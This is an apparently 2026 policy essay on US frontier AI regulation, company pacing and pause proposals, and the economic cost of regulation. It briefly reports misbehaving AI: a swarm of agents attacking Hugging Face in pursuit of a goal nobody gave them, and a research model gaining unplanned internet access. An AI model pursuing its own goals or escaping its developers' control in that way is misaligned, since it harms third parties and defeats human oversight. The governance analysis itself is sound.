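On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he told officials to end the other Biden measures on advanced AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the thinking at the time as a belief that the United States would win a race with China if the government left companies alone.

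The administration and its allies then tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The White House (2026) also proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, under which Congress would override many state rules, but Congress has not enacted it.

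The administration changed course in June 2026, when Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit certain frontier models for government review before release. This review is voluntary, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was compulsory, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* is only partly right to call the change a full circle in 17 months.

The clearest case of a government delaying frontier products came the same summer. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, after officials found that the model had capabilities similar to those behind the Anthropic restrictions. Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency. No AI safety law was involved, and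 no legislature had debated the criteria. This is good evidence that the US government can stop a release within weeks. But both companies had already trained the models, and delaying a model's sale does not by itself stop its developer from using it in research.

Trump still preferred promises to rules. On 29 September, he and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he now wants officials to use for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system.

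The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside audit could reveal a good deal, but the accord does not set a date for one or require the results to be public.

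### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. The draft would also override some state laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

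The thresholds resemble those in SB 53, but California uses its thresholds to determine which risks a company must write about, while Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when the government may act. "Imminent" is a demanding test for government action. A model might help its developer build a dangerous successor within a year and still pose no imminent risk itself.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The second claim is plausible because officials held back several models over the summer without having to justify their decisions in court.

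Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether its newest ideas could be put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company that circulates a bill is stating what it asks for, and that legislators will treat the text as a starting point for compromise. This seems right, since negotiation weakens bills more often than it strengthens them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

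Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Two public policy professors interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) disagree about whether it will become law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen how inaction hurt them and may cooperate.

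### From an option to pause to a plan for pacing

While the laws dealt with disclosure, leading companies began in 2026 to discuss how fast to develop AI. In February, however, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

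In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development. They did not propose doing so yet. They wanted laboratories to be able to verify that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could secretly get ahead during a pause. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide the pace of innovation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. The two positions are compatible.

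Later that month Amodei proposed to regulate AI as governments regulate aviation. An aircraft maker can't sell a new airliner until inspectors have certified it, and authorities can ground it afterwards. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* notes that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

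Some campaigners thought that it missed the main danger. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, argued that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. The comparison with aircraft supports him on this point, because a prototype aircraft can't hurt anyone while it sits in a hangar, but an AI model can do harm before it is released. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

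On 28 July, about a week after that incident became public, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and more than 1,200 by the next. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

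The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The letter is better evidence that the signatories were worried than that they would give anything up, since employees gave up very little by signing once their employer had endorsed the text.

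OpenAI was the first AI company to stop any of its development work. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

### Amodei's three steps and the response

In September, Amodei went further than the letter and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

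He also explained why he had thought little of the pause proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive anyone competently or act for long on their own, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His argument is reasonable about research on models but less so about institutions, because three more years to set up inspectors and negotiate with China would have been useful whatever the models of 2023 could do.

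His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

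Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second raises antitrust concerns, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei asked Washington for an exemption. ABC News reported that Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea", said OpenAI would do the same, and added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk agreed that the industry should slow down, and *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis did too.

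Trump rejected the slowdown that AI company CEOs had called for days earlier. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" raising things that wouldn't happen, and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the companies he was dismissing build most of the frontier models the United States is using to race China. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as insisting that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Without the government's help, the second step had no legal protection and there was nobody to carry out the third.

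Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators that autumn. Disclosure increased, but only somewhat, because the company redacted much of METR's evidence.

### Pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, before the model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

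Anthropic made smaller changes to its timetable. It now waits 14 days after training each model before letting the model do research on improving its successors. It also postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

He announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay proposes much stronger legislation than the draft bill that leaked six weeks earlier. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model, and the government could block internal training as well as commercial releases. A compulsory waiting period would limit the use of AI to improve AI, and other rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the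 industry. Amodei now wrote, as quoted by Stanton, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could endanger the public.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up Pachocki's idea of limits based on perplexity, which a company could exceed only after showing its safeguards were adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they presented these as limits on how far AI may surpass human ability, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

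Suppose companies set the first limit 10 percent below the perplexity of today's best model. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss would have to fall by about 0.105 to reach the limit. At the rate OpenAI's record has shown since February 2026, 0.156 a year, that would take about eight months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take almost five years. When the limit would start to constrain companies therefore depends heavily on the rate of progress, which changed sevenfold within one year.

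Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He objected that companies could game perplexity and that it leaves out reinforcement learning. These objections apply to using perplexity alone, not to limits in general, and companies could combine perplexity with tests of dangerous abilities. A harder problem is that the proposal gave no one the power to keep a company below a limit it wanted to exceed.

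### Are companies asking for rules that protect them?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules in its own interest. Established companies can gain even from strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by frightening people. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, distrusts Anthropic from the other side of the debate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. He also argues that Anthropic will revise the proposals if they hinder the company.

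Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares such evaluators to supervisors inside banks, but banks have those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and an evaluator who is paid the same will depend on Anthropic's funders. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

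The usual reply to Sacks's charge is that the rules spare small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, and Anthropic supported that exemption. Lawfare has also noted that Amodei often says regulation should not burden companies far from the frontier. Rules that bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not start-ups would be a poor way to keep start-ups out. This answers Sacks fairly well for existing laws, though it would not help a young company that suddenly needed to train at the frontier and had to pay for compulsory tests.

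Karpf's main complaint is that Anthropic wants to choose its own inspectors. His September claim that Amodei wanted to trust the industry to regulate itself was unfair to the June essay, which had asked for a government power to block releases. The leaked draft then made his claim look more accurate, because it set a very high bar for using that power, let companies pay their evaluators and overrode state laws. That would be regulatory capture through weak rules rather than strict ones. Both kinds are possible, and anyone can check a bill for them by looking at who pays the inspectors and who can block a release. A self-interested proposal may still be good. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stood to gain from a treaty that also protected the ozone layer.

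### What a short pause proves

OpenAI's pauses refute the strong claim that nobody can stop AI development because it has a momentum of its own. People at OpenAI chose to stop training its most capable models, then resumed eleven days later with stricter controls. The company kept its customers and investors, and no rival permanently overtook it.

OpenAI's two pauses had at most a small effect on speed. They lasted about 25 days in total, so even a complete halt would have lost only 7 percent of a year, and the first pause covered only part of the training. If a company were improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, it would still average almost 1.8 times its old pace over a year in which it lost 25 days. Staff can also do other work during a pause, such as analysing finished experiments.

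Suppose a company trains a new model every 91 days and can't start on the next until the newest one has joined the research. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 105 days, so the company would complete about three and a half cycles a year instead of four. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model would keep working during the wait. Still, unlike a single pause, such a rule would slow every cycle of the feedback loop, and a government could lengthen the wait if 14 days proved too short.

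Companies' willingness to pause is much harder to infer from these cases. Each company chose the timing, length and scope of its own pause, and no pause lasted long enough to threaten the company's position. Outsiders also cannot verify most of the details. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its competitors did not, which suggests that companies do not expect to stop alone when doing so becomes expensive. The export-control suspensions in the summer were a better test of outside control because the companies complied with a decision they had not made, but those suspensions restricted only products, not training.

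A convincing test would have to bind several companies at once, last long enough for one of them to gain by cheating, and let inspectors see the training clusters. Nobody has tried such a test yet. The closest thing to one currently scheduled is the end of Anthropic's delay in January, when the company itself will decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin training.

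## How much productivity would regulation cost?

OpenAI's eleven-day pause cost the rest of the economy almost nothing. People who object to regulating AI fear much larger losses, because they expect AI to make workers far more productive and think rules could delay this for years. Economists measure productivity as output per hour worked (labour productivity) or as output per unit of labour and capital combined (total factor productivity). To estimate what a rule would cost, we need a forecast of how much AI will add to productivity and a rough idea of how much of that gain the rule would delay or prevent.

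### How much AI might add

Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of up to fifty. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP over about a decade. Those by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton Budget Model are near the bottom of the range, Goldman Sachs's is in the middle, and the one by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements is near the top. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, according to the bank BMO. Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, but lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks at which its model fails, according to The Decoder's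 *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

| Forecast | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs (worldwide) | 7% | 0.7 points |
| Anthropic (revised) | 10–13% | 1.0–1.2 points |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 1.8–3.8 points |

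(Some of these are forecasts of GDP and others of productivity, so the comparison is rough.)

The Council of Economic Advisers thinks the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because spending on a data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not the AI inside later makes anyone more productive.

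### Why the forecasts differ

Acemoglu's calculation is simple enough to repeat:

productivity gain = share of tasks done with AI × labour cost saved on each × labour's share of all costs

In the April 2024 version, he assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each. Labour makes up about 57 percent of costs, so the productivity gain over the decade is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.71 percent. He then lowered this to 0.55 percent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that he expected smaller savings on work that depends more on context.

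*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same kind of formula and gets about 20 percent. It counts all of the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI could affect and assumes a productivity gain of 175 percent on each. It extrapolates that gain from experiments in which newer models helped consultants, data analysts and managers more than older ones did.

But the formula requires the percentage saved on a task's cost, which cannot exceed 100, and 175 percent is an increase in output per hour. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour takes 36 percent as long on each piece of work, a saving of 64 percent. With that figure the formula gives about 7 percent, which is still ten times Acemoglu's result because the calculation includes more than four times as many tasks and more than twice the saving on each.

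Bottlenecks could also limit the gains from AI. If AI drafts a contract in a minute but a partner still needs two days to approve it, the client hardly benefits. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* warns that tasks AI speeds up only a little could hold back the rest of a job in this way, but its original estimate of 1.8 points didn't account for this. The estimate also left out any improvement in AI models over the ten years, which lowered it by much more than ignoring bottlenecks raised it.

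The productivity gains from AI also depend on how quickly workers adopt it. Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Many of them may use it only occasionally. If they used AI for a tenth of their working hours and it saved them a quarter of that time, the savings would be about 1 percent of all working time in the economy.

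Experiments on single tasks usually find much larger productivity gains from AI. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, gives several examples. An AI assistant helped 5,179 customer support agents resolve 14 percent more issues per hour, and the newest agents gained about 34 percent. Software developers at three companies completed about 26 percent more tasks with AI. But a trial with 16 experienced programmers found that AI made them 19 percent slower, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Rinehart adds that the effects on whole firms are smaller than the effects on tasks.

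The low forecasts now look too low because they were based on the AI of early 2024. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, though he still thought companies were slow to adopt them in production. The highest forecasts would come true only if nearly every industry reorganised within a decade, much faster than factories did when they adopted electric motors.

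### What the figures for 2026 show

American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because the bureau had first reported 3.6 percent, and the revision alone was larger than most forecasts of AI's effect in a whole year. Productivity rose 2.4 percent over four quarters. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

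The timing of the recent improvement in productivity is evidence against giving AI much of the credit so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on total productivity still appears small and that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Its analysis was mostly finished in June, so it misses the latest quarters. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. In the Kansas City Fed's accompanying charts (2026), differences in AI adoption account for about 19 percent of the variation in industries' productivity growth, but less than 3 percent of the variation in how much their contributions to the national total changed.

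AI's effect is easier to see in the industries closest to it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per hour in this sector has risen unusually fast since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. It is unclear how much of this rise is due to AI, because software companies were among the first to adopt it but also had other reasons to grow.

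AI has probably added little to national productivity yet, so regulation can't have reduced that gain by much. The debate is about how much regulation would reduce gains over the next ten years.

### Compliance, delay and lost inventions

A rule can reduce output by making people spend time on compliance, delaying companies' adoption of a technology, or preventing an invention. These losses differ greatly in size and in how long they last, so it is a mistake to add them together as "the cost of regulation".

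Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth for ten years and nothing after that. Output then ends up about 5 percent higher than it would have been without AI. One possible rule would delay the whole process by a year. Another would permanently cut the annual gain by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45 points, perhaps because it discourages some inventions.

| | Gain with no rule | Loss from a one-year delay | Loss from a one-tenth cut |
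|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Year 5 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Year 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Each later year | 5% | None | 0.5% |
| Total loss after 10 years | | 5% of a year's output | 2.75% of a year's output |
| Total loss after 30 years | | 5% of a year's output | 12.75% of a year's output |

The delay costs 0.5 percent of output in each of ten years, after which the economy catches up. The total loss is about 5 percent of one year's output, or 1.5 trillion dollars in an economy of 30 trillion dollars, roughly the size of the American one. The cut costs little at first but eventually leaves output about 0.5 percent lower for good, a loss of 150 billion dollars every year. Its total cost overtakes that of the delay in the fifteenth year.

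An economy that adopts AI late catches up fully only if AI eventually stops adding to growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from those that keep raising growth, such as inventions that improve research itself. If AI raised growth by 0.5 points a year forever, an economy that started a year late would stay 0.5 percent behind, and the loss from the one-tenth cut would grow every year without limit. But a country that adopts AI a year late can start with better and cheaper models, which would help it catch up sooner.

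GDP also leaves out some of the harm that delaying AI causes. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues in *Regulating AI* that regulators should count the risks of slower AI too. He lists cancer deaths from delayed drugs, road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented, and children who go without a personal tutor. He is right to count these harms, but they matter much more for rules on medicines, cars and schools than for a rule that makes a frontier developer write a risk report.

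### Data protection: the best-studied case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. It provides the best evidence of what a broad technology law costs, because it applied to a huge number of companies from a known date and they can be compared with companies it didn't cover.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) uses records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Relative to the American companies, the European ones cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent. They behaved as though the law had made data about 20 percent more expensive.

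This doesn't mean that their total costs rose by 20 percent. For a hypothetical company where data made up a fifth of spending on information systems, and those systems made up a tenth of total costs, total costs would rise by 0.4 percent. Companies also had no good reason to keep some of the missing data, and one aim of the law was to persuade them to delete it.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries that sold a lot to Europeans with those that didn't. In the first group, profits fell by about 8 percent and sales by about 2 percent. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost double the average, while large technology companies lost little. But profits are a poor measure of productivity. A company that can no longer sell its customers' data loses profit, but the customers may be better off.

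The most alarming result comes from a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 (Janßen et al. 2022). It found that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and reduced the benefit to consumers by about a third, according to O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Many of the lost apps had few users. The larger loss came from a drop in new apps, whose numbers fell by half. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will become popular, so halving their number means fewer hits as well as fewer failures.

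That is an example of inventions never made, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Apps sell worldwide, so the study had no unaffected group to compare with, and other changes to the store in those years could explain part of the fall. The study also doesn't estimate the value of the privacy users gained.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. The block let economists study how suddenly losing an AI tool affected people's work. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared what programmers in Italy and in other European countries posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Their first paper covered more than 8,000 programmers and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Online searches and other data suggested that many Italians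 found ways around the block.

Their later paper, which covered over 36,000 programmers, found that after the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a while, and experienced ones became less productive only at routine tasks. Newspapers often repeat the earlier paper's result and leave out this one. Both papers cover a few days of work in early 2023, when AI was much less useful to programmers than today's agents are. A similar ban now would surely do more damage, at least until people switched to another model.

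The ease of switching also reduces the effect of other delays. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU 18 months after its American launch, but Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so they lost far less productivity than if the technology itself had been late.

### Inventions that firms decide not to make

Many French labour laws, including those requiring a works council and a profit-sharing scheme, apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, uses this threshold to test whether regulation discourages invention. If it does, firms just below 50 employees should invent less than slightly smaller firms, because a successful invention would make them grow past the threshold and take on the extra duties.

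The share of firms that patent drops sharply just below the threshold. Firms just below it also respond less to rising demand for their products, which gives most firms a reason to invent. The economists fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and found that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and lowered total innovation by about 5.4 percent.

The loss was almost entirely in incremental inventions. A firm that expects a breakthrough to multiply its sales is still willing to hire a few people to deal with the works council. The drop just below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the 5.4 percent figure depends on the model.

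### Did regulation cut American growth by 0.8 points a year?

People who oppose new rules often quote a much larger number. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020) estimated in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* that the build-up of federal regulation since 1980 had slowed American economic growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. They calculated that the economy would have been about 25 percent larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. Dawson and Seater (2013), whom O'Keefe and Frazier cite on how lost growth compounds, estimated a loss of about 2 percentage points a year since 1949.

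To get their figure, Coffey and colleagues counted words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules and matched them to 22 industries. They then fitted a model in which rules change how much companies invest. This method covers indirect effects that a survey of compliance staff would miss.

But a count of words gives a requirement to file a form the same weight as a requirement to rebuild a factory. It is also hard to tell whether rules hurt an industry or an industry in trouble attracts new rules. And the estimate counts only costs, because benefits such as cleaner air and safer cars barely appear in GDP. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) used the same word counts to test whether regulation explained the long decline in the number of new American companies, and found that it explained little or nothing. Tabarrok is a libertarian economist who had expected otherwise,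 which makes the result more persuasive.

A different method gives a far smaller number. *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (Andrews, Turban and Tyros, 2026), a paper for the OECD, identifies which occupations involve regulatory tasks and estimates the share of wages that companies pay for those tasks. In the United States, this share rose from 4.0 percent in 2012 to 4.2 percent in 2024. Comparing American states over time, the paper associates the increase with a 0.5 percent loss in labour productivity and a 0.4 percentage point fall in the share of workers employed by young firms.

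A loss of 0.5 percent over twelve years is about 0.04 points a year, or a twentieth of the well-known estimate of 0.8. The comparison is inexact because the two estimates cover different periods and the OECD paper measures only the rules that take up employees' time. The OECD result does suggest that compliance has side effects, since wasting an extra 0.2 percent of wages would by itself have reduced output by only about 0.2 percent. The rest of the loss could come from delays and discouraged businesses, or from other differences between states that the study didn't control for.

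The figure of 0.8 points a year seems far too high to use for a new AI law. It describes the build-up of the whole federal rulebook over three decades, so even if it is right, it doesn't show what effect one more rule would have.

### What compliance with AI rules might cost

California has had to publish estimates for its own rules. When the state passed a general privacy law in 2018, its economists put the initial cost of compliance at about 55 billion dollars, according to O'Keefe and Frazier. Its later proposal for rules on risk assessments and automated decisions is closer to AI regulation. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, goes through the official figures:

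| | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per business in the first year | 120 | 240–360 |
| Assumed cost per hour | $56.40 | $91.14 |
| Cost per business in the first year | $6,768 | $21,874–32,810 |
| Total in the first year | $207 million | $835 million |
| Total in each later year | $31–62 million | $125–250 million |

Nobody knew how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to comply, so the economists calculated totals for a quarter, half and all of them and took the average. Together, the two sets of rules would cost about a billion dollars in the first year, or less than 0.03 percent of California's output. The state later narrowed the rules before adopting them.

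Rinehart thinks the official numbers are too low, and he makes some good points. For example, small businesses would have to hire consultants, who charge much more than 56 dollars an hour. However, his ten-year totals look about ten times too high. He puts the cost of risk assessments at 4 to 7 billion dollars at a 2 percent discount rate, whereas the official costs in the table come to about 0.5 to 0.7 billion at that rate.

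Official estimates can also be too high. In a review that Rinehart cites, the Government Accountability Office found that one agency had underestimated its paperwork burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated its own by more than 12 million hours. The cost of President Obama's Clean Power Plan fell well below the forecast because renewable energy got cheaper.

Regulatory paperwork is trivial for frontier developers. Under Biden's executive order, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report on their most advanced models every quarter. It estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Industry groups objected that the estimate was much too low. The head of a payments company guessed that reporting would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even the higher figure is about 0.001 percent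 of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026.

Testing models and protecting their weights cost much more than reporting, and companies rarely publish what they spend. If each of 15 developers had to spend an extra $100 million a year, the total of $1.5 billion would be 0.005 percent of American output.

### Why small firms pay more

Much compliance work is the same for a company of any size. Somebody has to read the law, decide whether it applies, write a policy and perhaps pay a lawyer to check it. In estimating the cost of its privacy law, California assumed that a business with fewer than 20 employees would spend $50,000 and one with more than 500 would spend $2 million. That works out to $5,000 per employee for a business with 10 employees and $400 per employee for one with 5,000.

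A large company can also spread the cost over more sales. After the GDPR took effect, websites used fewer outside suppliers of advertising and analytics tools, and Google's share of that market rose. Furman warns that rules can become "a moat protecting incumbents" and says legislators should be suspicious when technology giants are enthusiastic about regulation.

Actual spending is less lopsided than this suggests, because legislators know about the problem and exempt many small firms. Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They found that the share was highest in workplaces with about 500 employees, which are too big for most exemptions but too small to spread the cost as widely as a giant can. (Their average is about a third of the OECD's figure for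 the United States, which shows how much depends on which tasks count as regulatory.)

Exemptions for small firms give them a reason to stay small, as the French firms with 49 employees show. Increasing duties gradually as firms grow would avoid the sudden jump, but it would make the law more complicated and so harder for small firms to follow.

### Can rules make companies more productive?

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can push companies to innovate, sometimes enough to cover the cost of complying. This became known as the Porter hypothesis. Porter and Claas van der Linde gave the example of Raytheon, an electronics and defence company that had to stop using CFCs to clean circuit boards. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but they eventually found a reusable cleaning agent that lowered the company's costs and improved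 the average quality of its products.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in 1995 that such examples prove little. If a cheaper cleaning agent was available, a company that wanted to make money should have found it without a law. For every company that saved money, as Raytheon did, there may be many that paid more. Porter answered that managers have limited time and often overlook savings until something forces them to look.

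The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Rules tend to produce more innovation of the kind they reward, as fuel prices did among carmakers. There is much less evidence that the innovation usually pays for itself. Albrizio, Kozluk and Zipperer (2017) found that after OECD countries tightened their environmental policies, productivity growth rose temporarily among the most advanced firms and slowed among the less productive ones.

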